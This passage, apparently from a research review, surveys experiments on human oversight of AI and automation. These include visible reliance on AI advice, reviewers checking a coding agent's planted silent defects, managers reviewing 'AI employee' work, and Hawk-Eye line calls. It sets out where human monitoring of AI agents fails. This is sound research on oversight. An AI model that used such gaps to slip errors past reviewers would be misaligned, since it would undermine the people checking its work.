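Visibility reduced switching from 30.5% to 26.2% of all images, and from 64% to 56% of the images where the worker and the AI disagreed. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Both effects lasted through all 50 images, and Almog found no sign that they differed by gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform.

These workers may have been trying harder. They spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, though the evidence for this is borderline. But their first answers were no more accurate, and they took no longer to decide whether to switch.

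Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible to an evaluator also didn't become better at choosing when to switch to its answer. When they followed the AI, they were right as often as workers whose reliance was private, and when they kept their own answer, they were right less often. To check this, Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the private group's data. That reduced the group's average gain from using the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

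The AI did this task better than any worker did alone, and every worker gained from using it. But a human-AI team is most useful when it beats the AI alone. When workers' reliance on the AI was private, 24.7% of them exceeded its 85% accuracy, compared with 18.5% when their reliance was visible.

The specialist saw everyone's accuracy, so the experiment tests the effect of also showing an employer workers' reliance, not the effect of monitoring in general. In this experiment, adding the reliance figure had no benefit for an employer who could already measure accuracy, and workers gave fewer correct answers.

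### What workers think reliance reveals

Vouching for workers' records made no detectable difference to their reliance on AI or their accuracy. It should have helped if they feared that relying on AI would make them look incompetent, but workers often explained that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. Almog intended the message to imitate a longer working relationship, but one sentence from an employer is a weak substitute for years with the same manager, so reviewers whose boss knows their work well may worry less.

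Almog also used Upwork's public feedback to find out what workers were afraid of. After the task, each worker chose whether the feedback that future employers would see should compliment their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Confidence was the choice of 11.9% of workers in the private group, compared with 25.8% of the workers who were told that the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups.

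The shift suggests that workers thought heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of themselves. But Almog had also reminded the second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the compliment could ease those concerns. Some workers may have been responding to this reminder. Almog left the information about AI use out of the feedback because about 30% of the workers objected to it.

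Workers also judged others the way they feared the specialist would judge them. Almog asked 93 returning workers, whose own reliance had been visible, to rate 20 real profiles of other returning workers, and paid them partly according to how well one of those people did on the next task. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point out of 100, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points. Three additional switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. In separate analyses of each rater, 70 had a statistically significant preference about reliance, and 69 of those raters penalised it.

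*Barriers to AI Adoption* treats this as a penalty for using AI, since the raters had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy. But raters might reasonably guess that, of two people with the same accuracy, the one who needed less help is more skilled and will do better next time. Either way, workers who expected a penalty for visibly relying on AI were right about how their peers would judge them.

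Other evaluators also seem to dislike signs of AI use. Almog and colleagues cite research by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which people assessing job applications to a charity marked down cover letters that looked as though ChatGPT had helped write them, even though nobody had told them to.

### The same effect with no job at stake

Fear of losing future work can't be the whole explanation. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same task to 220 Americans on Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. At the end, they had to join a one- or two-minute video call to learn whether they had won the bonus. For half of them, the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average.

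The review couldn't affect their pay, but the results were much like those on Upwork.

| | Upwork, reliance private | Upwork, reliance visible | Prolific, no review | Prolific, review on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
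| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

(In both experiments, the differences in switching and final accuracy are statistically significant, and those in first answers are not.)

Embarrassment is a plausible reason. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect one. Among those expecting a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had used the AI well, compared with 55 in the other group. They seem to have known they were turning down useful advice.

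The drop of 2.7 percentage points in participants' chance of winning $5 cost them about 14 cents on average, which many people would pay to avoid looking dependent on a machine in front of a stranger. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this concern exists, but weak evidence that it would persist if accuracy earned a large bonus. On the other hand, Almog recruited only people willing to appear on video, and so probably missed those who would have been most embarrassed.

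In this smaller experiment, the whole effect came from participants who weren't white. They cut their use of the AI by 9.6 percentage points more than white participants, who showed no response. Almog suggests that visible reliance on AI could put minority workers at a disadvantage. The concern is worth investigating, but the analysis was exploratory, and the Upwork experiment, which had twice as many participants, showed no such difference.

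### Why less reliance is not better oversight

The table shows that Almog's workers questioned the AI more often when someone was watching. They moved towards under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. A manager who saw only the extra questioning on a dashboard could mistake it for vigilance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People can therefore fail by under-relying as well as by over-relying.

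On Upwork, workers made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and got 2.7 fewer answers right. That is a large loss for each switch they avoided, about 0.63 of a correct answer.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* sets out a model of the choice. Suppose a worker's own answer has probability p of being right, and the AI's answer has probability κ. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ. If the worker also expects a penalty for each visible switch, the rule becomes

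switch if p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty measured in accuracy. For example, suppose κ is 0.85 and the worker would give up 0.10 of accuracy to avoid looking dependent on the AI. The worker then switches only when less than 75% sure. At 80% sure, the worker keeps the first answer, although switching would raise the chance of being right by five percentage points.

An employer who rewards AI use makes λ negative, which causes the opposite mistake. With λ at −0.10, the worker switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence is below 95%, so they give up answers that are 90% likely to be right for ones that are 85% likely. In the model, accuracy is highest when λ is zero and falls as λ moves away from zero in either direction. Amazon's token leaderboard would be an example of such a reward, though it counted activity rather than acceptance of the AI's answers.

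The model assumes that people make the best use of the AI when unobserved, but the Upwork workers didn't. They switched to the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements and scored 79.1%, but would have scored about 85% if they had accepted its answer every time. A modest reward for using the AI might therefore have improved their results, at least until they began accepting its mistakes too.

The AI was much better than the Upwork workers at this task. Their first answers were right only 55% of the time, and they couldn't look anything up to settle a disagreement. A refund reviewer who reads the order history may know more than the agent does, and the embarrassment that reduced accuracy on Upwork could then make her decisions more accurate. Suppose she is right in 70 of 100 disputed cases and the agent is right in the other 30. If fear of looking like a rubber stamp made her override the agent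 in all 100 instead of approving its proposals, the shop would get 40 more refunds right.

This may partly explain why accountability improved checking in the aviation experiments but visibility did not on Upwork. Skitka's students could look at a gauge that was always right, so anyone motivated to check could find the aid's mistakes. Almog chose an image task in which extra effort brings little benefit, and on Prolific, people who took longer were slightly less accurate. Refund reviewing is probably closer to the flight task, as long as the reviewer has time to open the order history.

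A reviewer also usually sees the agent's proposal before forming her own opinion, whereas Almog's workers answered first, so switching meant admitting that the AI had done better. A reviewer who approves a proposal makes no such admission, so she might worry less about how her reliance looks. Seeing the proposal first may also make her more likely to accept a mistake. Experiments in which people check agents' work for defects could test this.

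The workers Almog studied expected evaluators to disapprove of AI use, but some employers encourage it. Almog cites research by Grimon and Mills on child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and training taught them where they knew more than the tool did. The combination of people and AI brought gains. Almog suggests that this approach may have reduced the stigma of using the tool, but the training could explain the gains equally well.

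People can also use an AI's advice to protect themselves from blame. Almog mentions evidence from Albright that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame when they make visible mistakes. A refund reviewer could similarly think that approving a bad proposal is partly the agent's fault, while a mistaken override is entirely her own. Tracking her decisions will make her approve more if she expects her manager to see it that way, but override more if she expects the manager to suspect her of rubber-stamping. The shop can't predict which will happen without knowing what its reviewers think the manager wants to see.

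## Laboratory tests of people checking AI work

People who oversee AI agents usually receive finished work, such as a report or a block of code, and must decide how closely to examine it. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them work with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. Few of these experiments vary whether the reviewer is monitored. They mostly show how a reviewer's behaviour relates to the errors she catches, which an employer would need to know before judging her by her behaviour.

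### Steady automation and divided attention

Early experiments of this kind used flight simulators. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that the routine had missed.

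People were very good at noticing malfunctions when watching for them was their only task, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests a refund reviewer who also answers customers' calls is at more risk of complacency than one who only reviews. But people who work with AI agents often want to do something else while the agent runs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that operates a web browser. Eight of them wanted to leave it running and come back later.

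Experience may not prevent complacency either. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone doesn't overcome it.

### Better advice and less effort

A reviewer may also check less because she decides it isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, the effort of checking subtracts C, and checking always reveals the right answer, so she gets 1 − C if she checks. If she accepts the AI's advice without checking, her expected gain equals the probability that the advice is right. She therefore checks only when that probability is below 1 − C.

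Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI's advice is 75% likely to be right, she checks it, and all her decisions are correct. If a better AI's advice is 85% likely to be right, she accepts it, and 15% of her decisions are wrong. Accepting is the sensible choice because it is worth 0.85 to her and checking is worth only 0.80, but she makes more wrong decisions with the better AI.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three versions, and Dell'Acqua told those with AI how accurate their version was. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

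| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

(The figures are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

The less accurate AI made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer on each application, which is strong evidence that they put in less effort with the more accurate one. They didn't open significantly more sections of each application, so they seem to have spent the extra time reading or thinking.

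The evidence that recruiters with the less accurate AI made better decisions is much weaker. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = 0.5). These recruiters did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence in each decision, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He also notes that the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% by accepting all its advice, so in his view they relied on it too little. The same was true of most of the workers in Almog's image experiment. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking improves decisions because it always reveals the truth, but the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own.

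### A coding agent with hidden defects

Programming allows a fairer test of checking because a careful person can usually tell whether code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise an AI coding agent. Each person completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another, and failed visibly on the third.

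The code had to pass automatic tests before participants could hand it in. A silent defect passed these tests, so participants had to examine the code more closely to find it. A visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

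Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which they rated after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running an extra test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

One task was to write a billing function that adds up a gym member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too. For a member who paid $40 and then got $40 back, the correct total is $0, but the faulty code returned $40.

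Many reasonable checks would miss this error. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily expose it, and neither would asking the agent to check its own code. Even a test with a cancelled charge would give the right answer, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, the participant had to think to test a charge together with an equal refund, or notice the faulty line while reading the code. They then had to recognise that $40 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

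Nine of the 12 people who had the silent version of the billing task fixed it, the best result for any task. The worst result, one person in 12, was for a scheduling function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty code also merged classes that ran back to back, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00.

Overall, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Nearly all participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but many of their checks couldn't have exposed the defect.

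| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 |

In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. In the refund shop, a similar mistake would be to open the order history, read that the parcel never arrived, and still approve the agent's refusal.

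Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the share fixed. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervising a task requires the skill to do it, which people don't necessarily gain by delegating the task often.

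The 39% success rate may not carry over to other workplaces. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. A developer responsible for a payment system might check much more carefully. On the other hand, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three. Where faults are rarer, reviewers have less reason to look for them and might catch an even smaller share.

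### Feeling sure and being right

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect. Average confidence also varied little between tasks, from 3.83 to 4.50, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

A reviewer's feeling that she has checked enough is therefore a poor guide to whether she has. One participant ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. Passing tests are some evidence of quality, but the instructions said that these tests might not cover every requirement.

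Better displays of an agent's work can make this problem worse. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the agent's step-by-step log was long and tedious to review, and that people missed small but important errors. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, believed a log entry showing that three items had been added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. On a harder task, comparing the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, people and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

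Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident than those who missed one with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the test was so small. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clearer account of that process might therefore reassure people too much, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

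### Feedback and visible failures

Participants in the coding experiment resolved 27.8% of silent defects in round 1 and 51.4% in round 2. Between the rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three solutions, so some learned that code they had thought correct was faulty. One participant said this had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

Feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice could also explain it. By round 2, everyone had spent three tasks learning how the agent and the editor worked. Separating the effects of feedback and practice would require a group that did both rounds without seeing its results. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set probably doesn't explain the improvement.

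From round 1 to round 2, participants became better at interpreting what they found. In round 1, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 19 of 20 in round 2. They did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, so an employer that counted only whether its reviewers ran extra checks would have seen no improvement.

It is less clear whether participants became better at judging the agent's code in general. The paper reports how often they fixed faulty code, but not how often they needlessly changed correct code. Without that false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from greater sensitivity (being better at telling faulty code from correct code) and how much from a lower criterion (being more willing to call code faulty).

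Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in round 1 to 4.09 in round 2. More of them were right in round 2, so their confidence was better justified. But those who still missed the defect reported an average confidence of 3.94.

A visible failure might also make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure may briefly renew people's attention, and that one success may be enough for it to lapse.

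This result is suggestive at best. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A temporary rise in alertness after the visible failure would not explain a drop from 50% to 9%. Participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects that came before the failure, so their success rate should have returned to about 40% once the alertness wore off. One correct task may have made people unusually trusting, but the 9% figure could also arise if these six people happened to be weaker at finding defects.

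### Which signals tracked success

Each participant wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that took heart and breathing measurements, while software recorded the screen, keystrokes and cursor. The experiment can show which of these signals distinguished the people who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it. Because everyone was recorded, there was no comparison group to test whether recording changed how well people checked.

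| Signal | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in round 1, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in round 2, out of 5 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Time on the task was one of the clearest signs that a reviewer had found a defect, but some of the extra five minutes must have been spent fixing the defect and testing the result. Making every reviewer spend 11 minutes on a task would therefore not necessarily raise the catch rate.

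Time spent can also be a misleading measure of review quality when people are working on different tasks. Participants averaged 6.1 minutes on the silent version of the billing task, where nine of 12 fixed the defect, and 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, where one of 12 did, so ranking reviewers by time alone would have put the scheduling group first.

Pauses in typing were another strong signal of success. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor didn't distinguish them from participants who failed. Software that treats a still keyboard as idleness could therefore penalise careful reviewers. Rewarding pauses would make little sense either, because the software would record the same pause if a reviewer was looking at her phone.

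Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend significantly more time or run more tests than people who rated themselves lower. But when people rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect.

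Participants gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had fixed a defect knew it. Finding a mistake may make people feel thorough, so the ratings could partly reflect success rather than predict it. The correlation with time was also modest, at 0.26 within individuals, so time accounted for about 7% of the variation in their ratings.

Dissanayake and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether eye movements show how well people are checking. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect made fewer fixations (points where the gaze rests) per minute than those who didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The first result may therefore have reflected differences between people rather than how well they were checking.

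The watch's heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish successes from failures, or faulty code from correct code. They showed people becoming calmer as the session went on, perhaps because they were getting used to the laboratory. The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. Averages over a whole task could hide a brief reaction at the moment someone noticed a problem, so the result doesn't rule out a useful signal in measurements over shorter periods.

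Even the better signals don't yet justify scoring individual reviewers. The researchers found these signals by comparing tasks whose outcomes they already knew, and did not test whether they could predict success in a new group. Participants also had no reason to appear careful. If an employer used such signals to manage staff, reviewers could learn to wait before clicking "approve".

### When the AI has a job title

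How well people check a piece of work may also depend on who or what they believe produced it. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the author was an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that the author was a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

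Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. It did have an effect among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their organizational charts. These managers averaged 44 on a 100-point measure of review accuracy when they believed they had used an AI tool, and 7 points (about 16%) lower when they believed an AI employee had written the documents.

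This measure, called F1, combines recall (the share of errors a reviewer catches, R) with precision (the share of her flags that are right, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The managers' recall and precision both fell, which suggests that they became worse at telling errors from sound work as well as more reluctant to flag them. Greater reluctance alone would usually lead them to catch fewer errors but be right more often when they flagged one. The precision estimate is less certain than the recall estimate.

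The managers also held themselves less accountable under the AI-employee label. When they divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI system about 8 more. Their confidence in signing off the documents did not detectably change, although they caught fewer errors.

They were also 22 percentage points more likely to request a second reviewer when an unnecessary request would cost them money. Wiles and colleagues worry that such requests replace careful checking. But the payment scheme rewarded managers for requesting help if they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught most of them. This group decided correctly whether to request help about 17 percentage points more often under the AI-employee label. Some of these managers may have recognised that their review was poor, and in a real company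 a second reviewer might have caught what they missed.

The group from organizations with AI agents on their org charts was small. If it made up 23% of the people in the experiment, only about 60 of its members were under each label. These organizations are also larger and more often in technology or finance, though Wiles and colleagues found that neither size nor industry produced the same pattern.

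The descriptions of the AI differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, but that the AI "employee", ALEX-3, had been on their team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a colleague of six months less closely than an unfamiliar tool, whatever it was called. But managers in organizations without AI agents on their charts read the same descriptions, and the label did not significantly change their accuracy.

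Wiles and colleagues recommend making a named person accountable for each agent's work and setting minimum standards for reviewing it. In the aviation experiments, people who were accountable for accuracy did make fewer errors, but Wiles and colleagues did not test whether their recommendation would restore the managers' accuracy.

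## Records from workplaces and professional sport

Workplace records cover months or years of real decisions by people whose pay and reputations are at stake, but most don't show whether those decisions were correct. A refund log, for example, can show that a reviewer approved a case, but not whether she should have. Professional sport is an exception because cameras record where the ball went, so researchers can compare officials' decisions with what happened.

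In tennis and baseball, an automated system checks human officials, so the sports records are evidence about how people decide when they know a machine may publicly correct them. A refund reviewer instead checks an AI agent, but she would be in the officials' position if her employer used a second AI to audit her decisions.

### Line calls under Hawk-Eye

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares line calls in men's professional tennis with and without automated review. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call to have it reviewed by Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras. A screen in the stadium showed where the ball had landed, and Hawk-Eye's result replaced the officials' call if the two differed. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the review upheld the call.

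The remedy depended on which mistake the official had made. If a ball called in was shown to be out, the challenger usually won the point. Wrongly calling a ball out stopped a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire had to judge whether the call had affected play, and either award the point or order a replay. Players could dispute that decision too, which gave officials who wanted to avoid arguments a reason to call doubtful balls in.

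The study covers 698 matches, 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could use the same benchmark for both groups. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, and a tennis ball is 67 mm wide.

The records don't include the officials' original calls, so Almog and colleagues had to infer them. For example, if every shot in a point landed in but the player who hit last lost the point, an official must have wrongly called that shot out. The researchers used separate records of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned.

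Officials called more of the closest balls "in" when review was available. Without review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. The table shows how the rate of mistakes changed, after adjusting for ball speed, the score, the round and the type of tournament.

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | p |
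|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Called in | +8.6 | −0.1 to 16.3 | 0.052 |
| Up to 20 mm inside | Called out | −4.1 | −11.4 to 4.0 | 0.256 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside | Called out | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 | 0.028 |

Neither of the changes within 20 mm of the line is statistically significant by itself, though the first comes close. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. The change just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034), as one would expect if officials had become more willing to call balls in.

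This looks more like a change in the officials' criterion than in their ability to see where the ball landed. If calling a ball out counts as flagging it, the study's raw counts for all balls within 100 mm of the line give a criterion of about −0.06 without review and 0.04 with it, so officials became slightly more reluctant to call a ball out. Their sensitivity was about 2.2 without review and 2.3 with it, a difference that could be chance. These figures are rough because they pool easy and hard calls.

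Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that people take less care when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes, as an employer might fear. The total mistake rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The results behind that average differed by type of shot. The error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points on shots other than serves, a borderline result, and didn't change on serves overall. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 points from about 32%. Trying harder may not help officials much with serves, because they average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots.

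### Other explanations for the change

Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Nearly all the matches without review were played earlier, and a larger share of them were at top-tier events. The data also don't identify individual officials, so the two groups of matches may have had different officials.

Almog and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. The speed of the balls and their distance from the line were similar with and without review. A leading official of the period told them that the training, assessment and pool of umpires had not changed substantially, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

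The researchers also repeated the analysis using only events that appeared both with and without review. The 14.5-point contrast shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15). This may only be because the sample was smaller, with 17 tournaments instead of 35, but it makes it more plausible that chance or other changes in the sport explain the contrast.

Comparing calls within the same match avoids most of these problems. Officials called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye changed an "out" call to "in", and fewer after it changed an "in" call to "out".

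Some evidence suggests that officials reacted more strongly to corrections of wrong "out" calls than to corrections of wrong "in" calls, with a difference of 8.9 points per correction in one analysis (p = 0.032). But being challenged may affect officials even when they were right. When the researchers accounted for this by comparing reversed calls with upheld ones, the difference was 4.9 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.36). So officials seem to adjust after a public correction, but it is less certain that they do so because they dread the disputes that follow a wrong "out" call.

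Corrections to a shop's refund decisions could be just as uneven. If an auditing AI finds that a reviewer wrongly refused a refund, the shop can just send the money. But if she wrongly paid one, someone has to ask the customer to return it. A reviewer who wants to avoid that conversation may start refusing doubtful claims. She might make the same number of mistakes overall while denying more customers refunds they were owed.

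### When review is worth its cost

An organization deciding whether to buy such a system might estimate how many of its staff's current mistakes the system would correct. Almog and colleagues show that this estimate can be misleading, because people make different mistakes once they know about the review.

Their method needs five numbers for each type of mistake:

- E⁰ is the share of all calls that officials get wrong in this way without review.
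- E¹ is the same share with review, before any corrections.
- η is the fraction of those mistakes that review corrects.
- w is the loss from a mistake that nobody corrects.
- k is the cost of putting right a mistake that review does correct, such as replaying a point.

The saving per call from each type of mistake, before paying for the system, is

E⁰w − E¹[(1 − η)w + ηk]

The first term is the loss from mistakes without review. The second is the loss with review, which is the full w for each mistake that remains and k for each one that is remedied. The simpler calculation assumes that staff don't change their behaviour, so it uses E⁰ in both terms.

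| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Mistakes with review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Mistakes corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left after review | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Mistakes left if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |

(Totals come from unrounded figures.)

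If the officials had not changed how they made calls, review would have removed 3.68 mistakes per 100 close calls. With review, there were actually 4.86 fewer. If both types of mistake are equally costly and corrections cost nothing, the tournament could therefore justify spending about 32% more on review than the first figure suggests.

Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. Almog and colleagues use the higher figure and assume 625 close calls a week, or $80 per call. Their simple calculation, which leaves out the officials' response, finds that the system pays for itself if each uncorrected mistake costs the tournament at least $2,174. Including that response lowers the threshold to $1,645.

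Officials made more wrong "in" calls under review, so the comparison reverses if these cost more than about four times as much as wrong "out" calls. If a wrong "in" call costs $4,000 and a wrong "out" call costs $400, the system is worth buying according to the simple calculation, but the fuller one shows that it would lose money, even though the total number of mistakes still falls.

Correcting a mistake can also be expensive. If a replay does as much damage as the original mistake, correcting calls saves nothing, and review can cover its cost only by leading officials to make fewer mistakes. Each mistake would then have to cost $5,650 for the system to break even. The refund shop can also lose money on a refusal it later corrects, because a customer who gets her money after three weeks and two complaints may already have gone to a competitor.

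The calculation uses raw error rates, and the fall in total mistakes was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between matches, so some of the extra 32% may be due to chance. Whatever the true figure, an employer that tests an auditing AI on last year's decisions will learn how many of that year's mistakes the AI would have caught, but the employer's reviewers may make different mistakes next year.

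### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge that call. The Automated Ball-Strike system then displays the pitch's location and makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

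Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. For each season, they estimated where umpires drew the edge of the zone and how consistently they applied it. At each edge, their model gives the probability of a strike call as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

where d is how many inches the pitch was inside the official 2026 edge, with negative values for pitches outside it. The position α shows how far beyond that edge the umpires' own boundary lies. The width σ shows how gradually their calls change from balls to strikes, so a smaller σ means more consistent calls. The position resembles the criterion in signal detection theory, and the width is an inverse measure of sensitivity.

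In 2026, when the new system was introduced, the boundary of the strike zone that umpires called moved inward, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend since 2015 would predict. The change was clearest at the bottom and outside edges. Umpires' calls on pitches near the boundary were also more consistent than in most earlier seasons, but only about as consistent as the existing trend predicted.

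Umpires' mistakes also show the pattern. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of ordinary fastballs that passed no more than a few inches outside the 2026 zone, compared with 25.0% in 2026. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of fastballs just inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

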